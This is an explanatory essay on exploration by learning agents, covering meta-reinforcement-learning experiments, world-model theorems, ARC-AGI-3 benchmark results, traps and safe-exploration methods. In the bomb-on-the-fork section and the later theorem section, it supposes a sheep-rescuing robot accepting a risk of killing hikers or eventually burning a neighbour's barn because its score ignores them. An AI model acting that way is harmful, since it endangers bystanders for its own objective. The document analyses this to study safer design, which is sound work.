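The best policy across the training landscapes is the one an exact planner would follow if its initial beliefs matched how common each kind of landscape was during training. Training can therefore replace the planner's calculation, but the learned policy still depends on those beliefs. If no training landscape had a shortcut, the robot would learn never to look for one and would walk past any it met later.

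In 2017, groups led by Yan Duan and Jane Wang showed that networks with a memory can learn to explore in this way. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed that this depends on three conditions: tasks repeat, so that early information stays useful; the agent remembers earlier episodes; and training gives an action credit for rewards that come much later. The sheep robot likewise needed a landscape that persists between rounds, a memory and a long enough horizon.

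### Taking the conditions away

The agent in these experiments was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Rentschler and Roberts retrained it to estimate the value of each available action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. It always took the action with the highest estimate and received no exploration bonus.

One task was a bandit problem with three machines, each with its own fixed probability of giving a reward. The other was Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in *t* steps gave a reward of 1/*t*, so shorter routes earned more. After every episode, new machines or a new map replaced the old ones with probability 1/*n*, so each version of a task lasted *n* episodes on average. Before each test, the experimenters filled the agent's memory with a record of random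 play.

The scores below are scaled so that an agent acting at random averages 0 and an oracle that already knows what to do scores 1.

| Average episodes per task (*n*) | Epsilon-greedy, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, bandit | Trained agent, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
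| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

The trained agent beat Thompson sampling, the rule that acts on a random guess about the world. Rentschler and Roberts had expected this, because Thompson sampling is designed for good long-run results and leaves room for improvement in short games. Exact planning also beat Thompson sampling in the sheep game.

When every episode brings new machines, nothing the agent learns can help it later. Its score of 0.043 has a margin of error of 0.130, so it is indistinguishable from random play. (No rule can do better or worse than chance in that case. The two standard rules still score slightly below zero by more than their margins of error, probably because the random agent's average is itself an estimate.)

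Memory mattered just as much. Its size is in *tokens*, the small units in which a language model reads its input.

| Memory in tokens | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | – |

In the bandit, the agent did best with 256 tokens of memory. More than that didn't help, and with 32 tokens it did no better than chance. The agent needed much more memory in Frozen Lake, because episodes take many steps and a short memory can't hold enough of that experience.

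Rentschler and Roberts removed long-term credit by reducing the discount factor between episodes from 0.9 to 0, so that training gave an action no credit for anything that happened in later episodes. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 in Frozen Lake but barely changed in the bandit.

### Why the bandit agent kept exploring

The bandit result surprised Rentschler and Roberts, because an agent that cares only about the next payout has no reason to learn.

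Rentschler and Roberts explain this exploration as an accidental form of Thompson sampling. Because the network gets no credit for later episodes, it learns to predict each machine's next payout. A perfect predictor would predict the average payout given the evidence so far, and an agent that acted on it would be purely greedy. But a language model's output also shifts with irrelevant details of a long and messy input. If these shifts are larger when there is little evidence, each estimate resembles a random draw from the plausible payouts. Thompson sampling makes such a draw for each machine and picks the machine with the highest one. To support this explanation, Rentschler and Roberts ran the same machines many times with different random play in the agent's memory. The agent's choices varied from run to run early on and then settled down. The researchers say they have not established the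 mechanism theoretically.

Ordinary greed might explain part of the result. Suppose each machine's probability of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A greedy learner then starts with an estimate of 1/2 for every machine. If its first pull fails, its estimate for that machine drops to 1/3 and it moves to another, without trying to learn. Assuming it stays when estimates are tied, it would stay with its first machine forever only 31 percent of the time, and those machines would pay out 81 percent of the time on average. Its early choices would also vary between runs, because they would depend on which pulls succeeded.

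The fork is a harder test because it looks worse than the known path from the start. The known path never gives less reward than expected, so a greedy robot has no reason to try the fork. A bandit with one reliable machine that gives more reward than the average of the others would show more clearly whether a trained agent gives up reward to learn.

Frozen Lake comes closer to such a test, because a detour into unknown parts of the map uses up steps and may end in a hole. The gap between 0.670 and 0.408 is therefore the study's best evidence that an agent can learn to explore to gain later reward. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments mostly measured exploration by total reward and did not count the choices that gave up reward for information.

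Rentschler and Roberts also recorded where the agent spent its time on one map over ten trials. In the first three episodes, it spent about 9 percent of its steps in holes and almost none at the goal. From the eighth episode on, it spent 0.2 percent in holes and 2.1 percent at the goal. However, the agent wasted many steps walking into walls. In some trials it never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.

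### Random play did the exploring in training

The agent learned from records of play in which a program picked every action at random, not from data it collected itself. The study therefore shows that maximizing reward can produce an agent that explores when tested, but the exploration needed for its training came from random play.

This works with three machines or a small grid, where an agent acting at random soon finds everything important. On the route with 20 forks, the sheep would almost never appear in the training data. An agent that gathered its own data greedily could have a similar problem, because if it never took the fork during training, it would have no evidence that doing so leads to more reward. Meta-reinforcement learning lets an agent explore efficiently in each new task, but the exploration problem still has to be solved once, during training.

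Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that their conditions may not be sufficient and that their results may not carry over to more complex tasks. They still advise designers to work on memory and varied tasks more than on exploration bonuses. That advice seems reasonable for families of tasks in which random play sometimes succeeds. If random play almost never succeeds, designers would need a bonus, a curriculum or examples from a more skilled player to get training started.

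### What a capable agent must already know

The case for instrumental curiosity assumes that a better world model leads to better plans. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, conversely, an agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate world model, even if its designers never gave it one. This contradicts the hope, dating back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that agents could become generally capable by reacting to the world without modelling it.

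The theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states, where the results of each action have fixed probabilities and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition rules out anything like Tegmark's bomb. The agent sees the complete state of the world, doesn't choose at random, and takes goals as instructions. A goal can be a chain of subgoals, such as reaching the pasture and then the barn, and can include alternatives. For every goal with chains of up to *n* subgoals, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

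The proof works by giving the agent choices and inferring its model from the ones it makes. Suppose a gate in the sheep landscape opens with probability *p* whenever the robot pushes it.

1. Give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first, and then the gate must open at most *k* times in the next 100 pushes. Or it can turn right first, and then the gate must open more than *k* times.
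2. The robot can't influence the gate, so it does best by picking the more likely result. Its first turn shows which result its policy favors.
3. Repeat this with every *k* from 0 to 99. For small values the robot should turn right and for large values left. The value at which it switches, divided by 100, is an estimate of *p*.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate is at most

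$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *p* is 0.3, an agent that handles chains of 101 subgoals with δ = 0.1 must contain an estimate of *p* within about 7 percentage points of the truth. With δ = 0.9, which allows the agent to succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the estimate can be off by about 20 points. If the chains have 10,001 subgoals, even this weak agent's estimate must be within 2 points. The bound is less informative about rare events, which an imperfect agent may not need to learn about.

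Richens and colleagues prove, however, that if an agent cares only about the state right after its next action, even the best possible policy gives no information about the probabilities, because the agent's choices are always consistent with a world in which all actions have the same effects. An agent needs a world model, and has a reason to explore, only if it looks further ahead.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data could manage longer chains. The models recovered from them were also more accurate, and their error shrank roughly as 1/√*n*. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption.

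### Agents that choose at random or can't see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The extension needs δ to be less than 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two turns would succeed at least half as often as the best agent without knowing anything about the gate. For chains of 2*n* + 1 subgoals, the error is at most

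$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac{1}{n},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With *p* = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and chains of 201 subgoals, this comes to about 7.4 percentage points, while the original theorem gives 4.8 for an agent that doesn't randomize. An agent that randomizes can therefore have a somewhat less accurate model, but it still needs one.

For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes improves the original result by using simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, such as one successful push or several failed pushes in a row. Suppose the robot prefers to bet on three failures in a row over a single success, but on a single success over four failures in a row. If it chooses perfectly, *p* must be less than (1 − *p*)³ and more than (1 − *p*)⁴, so these two choices place *p* between about 0.276 and 0.318. The method's error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*,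 faster than 1/√*n*, and the method requires competence at far fewer goals. For imperfect agents, Cifuentes proves this version only for δ below 1/2.

The theorem for randomizing agents also applies when the agent sees only part of the world's state, or none of it, because the theorem defines goals by what really happens, with no time limit. A blindfolded robot would only have to make the right first turn. It could then wander at random, push the gate whenever it bumped into it, and meet its goal without noticing. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals referred only to what it could observe might not need to know the true probabilities.

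### A model is not evidence of curiosity

None of these theorems shows that the agent sought the information in its model. The agents in the experiment by Richens and colleagues learned from records of random actions, so they acquired good models without choosing what to observe. A robot could also get its model from a map or from another robot's exploration.

The proofs require the agent to know the answer in advance, because its first turn commits it to one of the two results. If a robot arrived knowing nothing and planned to test the gate a few times before deciding, its first turn would already have made the choice. It might explore very well and still fail the theorem's condition. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

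The theorems strengthen one step in the argument for curiosity. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent meant to pursue many long goals in a world nobody has mapped will have to learn some of what it needs to know while acting. This applies only weakly to Tegmark's robot, because it has only one goal and may never need to know how most of its landscape works.

### Games without instructions

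Language models learn much of what they know from human-written text, so testing whether they can explore requires a world that the text doesn't describe. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, presents small games made for this purpose. The foundation runs a series of tests of how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills.

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click on a chosen cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and simple physics. Each has at least six levels, the first of which is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. To make sure luck would not be enough, the developers required that a program playing at random for a million steps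 fail to beat any level after the first.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. It includes no bonus for novelty, and exploratory actions count like any others, so a player does well by exploring only as much as it needs to. Thinking between actions doesn't count, so a system can replace some exploration with long reasoning before each move. Unlike the sheep robot, which knows that it wants sheep in the barn, the player also has to explore to find out what the game rewards.

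When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. That result, which made exploration by language models look very weak, is now out of date.

Later scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official harness. The Decoder reported that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests in which the model kept its reasoning and condensed older material when its memory filled up. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model in the official rankings had got past the first.

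ARC Prize may now report results under two conditions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of OpenAI's newer model, from September 2026, on games that are not public:

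| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The model's best score is 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the fairer basis for comparison with other companies' models. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the model scored higher with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. This fits the results of Rentschler and Roberts, whose agent also needed to remember what it had tried, although the two harnesses differ in more than memory size.

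GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about 52 percent fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level, out of roughly 500 members of the public. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more exploratory actions than people, even in games they could solve.

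Astra also kept unusually compact notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. In a different setup where it could run its own code, it wrote several programs for a maze game with guards, including one that compared its predictions with what it observed. It was building and checking a world model, and the game rewarded this only through progress toward a win.

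These scores show that a language-model agent can find the information it needs in an unfamiliar game and use it. They don't show whether it learned this from rewards for success, an exploration bonus or practice on similar games. Practice is a realistic possibility, since the foundation's paper says that developers had probably trained models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks. The paper cites a model that used the benchmark's color code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. ARC Prize also warns that the new games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world.

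### What players were trying to do

A player who pushes a block three times may be testing it, carrying out a plan or repeating a mistake, and counting the pushes doesn't show which. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, therefore asked people to say what they were thinking as they played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They kept 144 completed games from 64 people and compared them with records of language models playing the same games, including any reasoning the developers had released.

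GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the actions by purpose. The figures for language models come from 119 successful games, each played with one of three specially designed harnesses.

| Purpose of the actions | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal or subgoal | 47.2 | 57.1 |
| Gathering information | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| Both | 28.4 | 30.5 |

The human shares add up to 84.7 percent, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the remainder. If we leave it out and rescale, people spent about 56 percent of their actions on goals, 11 percent on information and 34 percent on both, which is very close to the models' shares. In both groups, most information came from actions that also served a goal. One player, for example, tried to connect two shapes partly to win and partly to see what would happen.

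People and models each tested a specific hypothesis in about 49 percent of their information-gathering actions. One person, for example, guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport their character, drew it, and checked where the character ended up. People explored without any hypothesis in 41 percent of these actions, compared with 11 percent for the models. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because another 36 percent of the models' actions combined several kinds of information gathering, while almost none of the people's did.

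The study can't show whether exploring more makes a player more likely to win, because the comparison includes only successful games. People who gave up may have explored too little, or so much that they ran out of time. The instructions also told participants that they needed to experiment, and that a detailed commentary mattered more than speed, so their choices may differ from those of people playing on their own. The harnesses similarly influenced the models. OPINE-World, for example, has hypothesis testing built in, so some of the exploration in its games comes from the people who wrote the harness.

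The labels are another source of doubt. One of the researchers checked 30 stretches of play and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on all of them, but with so few cases the error rate could still be nearly 10 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had also played some of the games it was labelling. Players' stated reasons may be incomplete too, since people don't say everything they think and a model's released reasoning may not include everything that influenced its choice.

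Some players needed less exploration because they guessed the rules. People correctly identified 4 percent of the game mechanisms before first seeing them work, and the models in the three harnesses identified between 7 and 11 percent. One model recognized that a game resembled peg solitaire, and another compared a game to the puzzle Lights Out. A correct guess reduces the value of further information, just as meeting a shepherd with a map would reduce it for the sheep robot. But the games were public, and Liu and colleagues note that early recognition alone can't show whether a model had seen them in training.

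## Harm done while exploring

Trial and error works only if the learner survives its errors and can repair the damage. The robot could recover from a dead end in the repeated game, but not from running into the bomb in Tegmark's landscape.

### Traps and ergodic environments

A *trap* is a situation in which an agent permanently loses some of its options. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines it mathematically as a state that makes the agent's regret grow at least in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next. For example, a destroyed robot falls another 10 sheep behind a robot on the known path each round.

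An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this informally as a world where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The sheep game without the bomb is like this, because each round starts again at the fork. A robot helicopter's world is not, because the helicopter can't recover by itself after a crash. (Usage varies. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reserves "ergodic" for a stricter condition and calls environments of this kind "communicating".)

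No learning rule can avoid traps without some prior knowledge or help. In Kosoy's example, an agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world the actions are swapped, and the agent can't tell which world it is in. If it starts with the first action with probability *x*, over *T* steps it loses about (1 − *x*)*T* on average in the first world and *xT* in the second. At least one of these losses is *T*/2 or more.

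An untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so an agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

### Guarantees that assume traps away

Most performance guarantees for learning algorithms rely on an assumption that removes this problem, and many assume that the environment is ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses a related condition called *recoverability*. Roughly, an agent that has followed the worst possible policy for a long time must still be able to switch to the best one and do almost as well as if it had followed the best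 one all along.

Other guarantees depend on resetting the agent to its starting state after each episode, so no damage lasts. A third approach allows lasting damage but doesn't count it, since it compares the agent only with the best any policy could do from the agent's current position. As Plaut and colleagues note, an agent that has chosen Hell then counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there.

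Algorithms designed for such guarantees can act recklessly when the assumptions fail. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, the epsilon-greedy sheep robot goes to the fork in 5 percent of rounds, so if the fork hides a bomb, the robot has a 99.4 percent chance of hitting it within 100 rounds.

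Even an agent that knows where the traps are may choose to enter one if its horizon is short. Suppose a path saves 16 sheep and then destroys the robot. With a discount factor below 0.375, the robot values those 16 sheep more than saving 10 sheep a round forever, so it takes the path. Its regret, measured in undiscounted sheep, then grows by 10 each round. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that without recoverability, even the best policy for discounted rewards can have regret that grows in proportion to time.

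### A bomb on the fork

The repeated sheep game can show how much danger a planner should accept. Let *q* be the probability that the fork hides a bomb that permanently destroys the robot before it saves any sheep. If there is no bomb, the fork is still a shortcut with probability 0.3 and a dead end otherwise.

Over *N* rounds, the known path saves 10*N* sheep. Trying the fork in the first round saves 11.8*N* − 4.2 sheep on average if there is no bomb, and none if there is. The robot should therefore try the fork when

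$$(1-q)(11.8N-4.2)>10N,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{1.8N-4.2}{11.8N-4.2}$$

| Rounds | Known path | Fork first, if there is no bomb | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 31.2 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 40 | 43 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 113.8 | 12.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,175.8 | 15.0% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.3% |

A longer horizon makes the robot willing to take a larger risk. With more rounds ahead, it has more to lose, but it also has more rounds in which to use a shortcut, while the 2.4 sheep it expects to lose on the first trip stay the same. As the horizon grows, that fixed loss becomes negligible, and the largest risk the robot will accept approaches 15.3 percent, which is the 1.8 extra sheep per round divided by the 11.8 that a surviving robot averages.

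These thresholds are for a robot that cares only about the average number of sheep. With ten rounds left and *q* at 12 percent, it accepts about a one in eight chance of destruction for an average gain of 0.14 sheep.

The horizon has the opposite effect if the danger is present on every trip. Suppose the robot knows the fork is a shortcut, but each trip along it has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot before it reaches the sheep. The robot should stay on the known path while more than 46 rounds remain, because being destroyed that early would prevent too many future rescues, and then take the shortcut in each of the last 46 rounds.

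Suppose the bomb would also kill some hikers near the fork. If the robot's score counts only sheep, the threshold over ten rounds is still 12.1 percent. It changes only if the designers include the hikers in the score. If they count an explosion as a further loss of 100 sheep, the threshold falls to 6.5 percent, and at 1,000 sheep it falls to 1.2 percent. If the blast would kill the hikers but leave the robot, the path and the sheep unharmed, a robot that counts only sheep should take the fork even if it is certain there is a bomb. This robot is cautious only because it has to survive to save sheep, so it protects bystanders only when the same accident would also stop it from doing so.

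### Agents that must succeed in every world

A robot that knows *q* can decide that the fork is too dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proved in a 2020 paper, revised in 2021, that an agent that keeps refusing dangerous experiments can't become optimal in every computable environment. An environment is *computable* if a program could calculate the probability of anything that might happen in it, to any precision. This includes worlds with traps and worlds whose rules change over time.

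Their theorem uses two standards from work by Lattimore and Hutter in 2011. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the value of policy π in environment ν after the history $h_{<t}$. This is the expected discounted reward from that point on, scaled so that the highest reward at every step is worth 1. Let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the value of the best policy from the same point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, with probability 1,

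$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\bigr]=0$$

An agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap only has to vanish on average:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\bigl[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<k})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<k})\bigr]=0$$

For example, a sheep robot that takes a known dead end in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so only 20 times in its first million rounds. Its average gap approaches zero, so its behavior in this game meets the weak standard. It fails the strong standard because it keeps making a mistake of the same size.

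Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, so a destroyed agent can meet them. They are much weaker than a requirement of low regret, which also counts what the agent lost by falling into a trap. Researchers already knew that agents with low regret in ergodic worlds fall into traps in non-ergodic ones. Cohen and colleagues showed that agents that meet even these weaker standards end up destroyed or incapacitated.

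The theorem also relies on the *No Heaven assumption* that no course of action in the agent's actual environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the highest reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive almost the highest reward almost all the time. A sheep robot that can never save more than 16 of the 20 sheep satisfies the assumption, because its value never exceeds 0.8 on a scale where saving all 20 is worth 1.

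### Trying everything

The main step in the proof is a lemma that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must "try everything" infinitely often. More exactly, if a recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring, then with probability 1 the agent will follow any given computable policy from that kind of situation, for any given number of steps, infinitely many times.

Suppose there is an empty quarry beside the path. The robot has entered it seven times, found nothing, and will never enter it again. The proof shows that such a robot can't be strongly asymptotically optimal:

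1. Imagine a second world that is exactly like the real one until the robot enters the quarry for the eighth time. From then on, it gets the highest possible reward forever. If the real world is computable, so is this one.
2. The robot never makes an eighth visit, so everything it observes is the same in both worlds, and it behaves the same way in both.
3. In the second world, entering the quarry always has a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the value of what the robot actually does stays below 1 and doesn't approach it.
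4. The gap between the best policy and the robot's policy in the second world therefore never vanishes. This contradicts the requirement that the robot become optimal in every computable world.

The same argument rules out stopping after any finite number of visits. Cohen and colleagues extend it by induction from single actions to longer sequences. The argument holds however unlikely the second world is, because the guarantee has to hold in all computable worlds.

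Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed computable policy would, with at least some fixed probability ε, cause the event within a fixed number of steps. By the lemma, the agent carries out that policy infinitely many times. The chance that *n* separate attempts all fail is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero. This proves the theorem that, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible.

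If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They compare it to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem is slightly weaker and covers only events that the agent has the opportunity to cause for a lasting share of its time.

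The proof works for any definition of destruction because the theorem is true of any event, including harm to others. If the robot keeps having opportunities to burn down a neighbor's barn, it will eventually do so or lose the ability to.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem gives no date for the disaster. Suppose an agent explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t*, and each exploration has a 1 percent chance of destroying it. The agent will never explore for the last time while it survives, so it is sure to be destroyed eventually. But it expects only about 28 explorations in its first trillion steps, and has about a 75 percent chance of surviving them. (This schedule isn't enough for asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, because it can miss opportunities that arise very rarely.)

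"Incapacitated" may also be too strong a word for the agent in simple worlds. If the farmer digs up the only bomb, the robot can no longer destroy itself but can still do everything useful it could do before. Cohen and colleagues make a similar exception for a chess program, but argue that a person or an autopilot would lose a huge amount of ability if they lost all access to destruction.

The theorem's most important limit is that few designers need optimality in every computable world. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, one commenter objected that he knows the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so he doesn't need to explore as if they might. Michael Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. His reply seems right, but it is a weaker claim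 than the theorem, because an agent that is confident about much of the world can refuse most dangerous experiments without losing much.

The theorem also doesn't apply to Bayes-optimal agents that stop exploring, like the one in another of the paper's examples that gave up testing an uncertain action. Wei Dai asked in the same discussion why Cohen didn't conclude that designers should aim for Bayes-optimality instead. Cohen answered that such an agent may balance learning and safety badly, because how much it explores depends entirely on its prior. The sheep robot has the same problem. If it thinks *q* is 5 percent when the true value is 30 percent, it will try the fork with ten rounds left and save about 80 sheep on average instead of 100.

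Another commenter, writing a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with the formal result but argued that some exploration can still be safe. For example, he tries foods he may not enjoy but is quite confident won't poison him. An agent can explore this way if it already has a world model that is reliable about dangers, even if vague about everything else.

### Practicing where mistakes don't count

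Designers can let the agent make its mistakes in a simulation, where the robot can hit a bomb a million times and destroy nothing. This only helps if the simulation includes the real dangers. Suppose a robot trains in simulated landscapes where forks never hide bombs, learns to try them at once, and then plays ten rounds in a real landscape where *q* is 20 percent. It will save 91 sheep on average, 9 fewer than if it had stayed on the known path.

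*SafeDojo* (2026) has robots practice in a learned world model instead of a hand-built simulator. It trains policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and a video model predicts what the camera would see after each movement. The video model learned from clean recordings of real demonstrations, but during practice it has to continue from its own predictions. To make the model more tolerant of its errors, *SafeDojo* sometimes freezes the input frames during the model's training. This may make the predictions steadier, but the robot still can't encounter a danger in practice that the model never learned to predict.

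For software agents, the real environment can sometimes provide the same protection. *Planarian* (2026) describes saving an agent's environment so that the agent can undo unwanted changes and try alternatives without their effects interfering with one another. The agent's own record of events can always be restored to an earlier point, but the agent's effects on the world often can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that leave the world unchanged, actions with an exact inverse, and actions with no practical remedy.

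Before acting, an agent also needs to know which of its actions can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that each of an agent's tools carry a declaration of how reversible its effects are. These declarations protect people only if they are accurate. The paper explicitly addresses disclosure, which is a hard case because deleting a message doesn't make its reader forget it.

### Keeping a way back

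In physical environments, the agent can limit itself to steps it can probably retrace. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-*safe* if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can get back to its starting point with probability at least δ. They compare this to a novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to land safely just by shutting the engine down.

Over ten rounds, the sheep robot with δ set to 0.95 may try the fork only if *q* is at most 5 percent, although trying it would raise the robot's expected score for any *q* up to 12.1 percent. At *q* = 10 percent, the rule lowers that score by 2.4 sheep on average. Unlike the earlier thresholds, this limit doesn't rise with the number of rounds. The limit still doesn't protect the hikers, because a robot can do a great deal of damage and get home safely.

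Defining a way back is difficult. A list of safe places isn't enough, because a place may be safe to visit once but disastrous to visit repeatedly. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough either. Suppose a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other ending in a bog. A robot that doesn't know which is which has only a 50 percent chance of returning, even though it is certain that a route home exists.

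Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their robot never exceeds the permitted risk, as calculated from its beliefs, but it may reject some explorations that would have been safe. The method could handle grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, and the tests included a problem based on Martian terrain.

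The robot also needs evidence about a place before it goes there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) has the agent use what it has observed elsewhere to infer which new states are safe. The agent enters a new state only if it can get there and back through states it has classified as safe. This works for dangers that vary gradually, such as steepness, but observations made a meter from a buried bomb may show no sign of it.

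### Safety throughout training

An agent can do damage while it is still learning a safe policy. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore requires every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one. Ruling out only the unsafe states themselves doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent close to one may already be unable to avoid it. A car one meter from a wall is undamaged, but at high speed it will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

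*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that an agent can stay safe with high probability while it learns everything it can safely learn about how its environment works, up to a chosen tolerance and in a limited time. The proof applies only if the agent starts in a region it already knows is safe. The agent then acts on pessimistic assumptions and extends that region as it collects data.

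*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a cautious policy known to be safe. The agent returns to this policy when it cannot rule out that its own choice is dangerous. As a result, it may treat even the best safe policy as unsafe until it has learned enough.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and related systems, explains that many other methods limit only the average harm from accidents. A robot limited to an average of one broken fence per trip could break none on nine trips and ten on the next. Filters called *shields*, which block dangerous actions as they arise, can protect individual trips, but only if their simplified model of the world is accurate. The survey notes that an accurate model is difficult to achieve when a robot handles objects.

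Developers often train language models on people's judgments of their answers, and may aim for the most helpful model that stays within limits on toxicity, deception or privacy violations. Even if the final model stays within these limits, earlier versions may break them during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every model run during training to stay within the limits, including the slightly altered versions tested to find improvements.

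Its method adds a *barrier*, a term that pushes back more strongly as the model approaches a limit. With a logarithmic barrier, the push is proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the remaining margin. The method has to estimate *m*, and the same error distorts the push more near the limit. If the true margin is 0.1 and the estimate is off by 0.005 in either direction, the push is between 9.5 and 10.5 instead of 10. If the true margin is 0.01, the same errors put it between 67 and 200 instead of 100. Getting close to the limit safely therefore requires much better measurements or much smaller steps.

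### Planning for the worst

A more cautious planner chooses the action whose worst possible result is best. It avoids nearly all the harm of exploration because it almost never explores. If there might be a bomb on the fork, it would never go there, however small *q* was. But it would also stay away if there were certainly no bomb, because over ten rounds trying the fork could save as few as 94 sheep, while the known path is sure to save 100. On a single trip, it wouldn't even spend a minute looking from the rise, since looking saves only 9 sheep if the fork is a dead end.

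The Γ-maximin rule, which the robot followed at the sign of unknown reliability, is milder. If the robot knows only that *q* is between 0 and 20 percent, it plans for 20 percent and stays on the known path. If new evidence lowers the upper limit to 10 percent, trying the fork saves at least 102.4 sheep on average, so the robot takes it. The guarantee holds only if the true *q* lies within the range, and the robot needs some way to narrow that range without taking the fork. Moldovan and Abbeel add that one such method seems impossible to use for limiting danger while the agent pursues a separate exploration goal.

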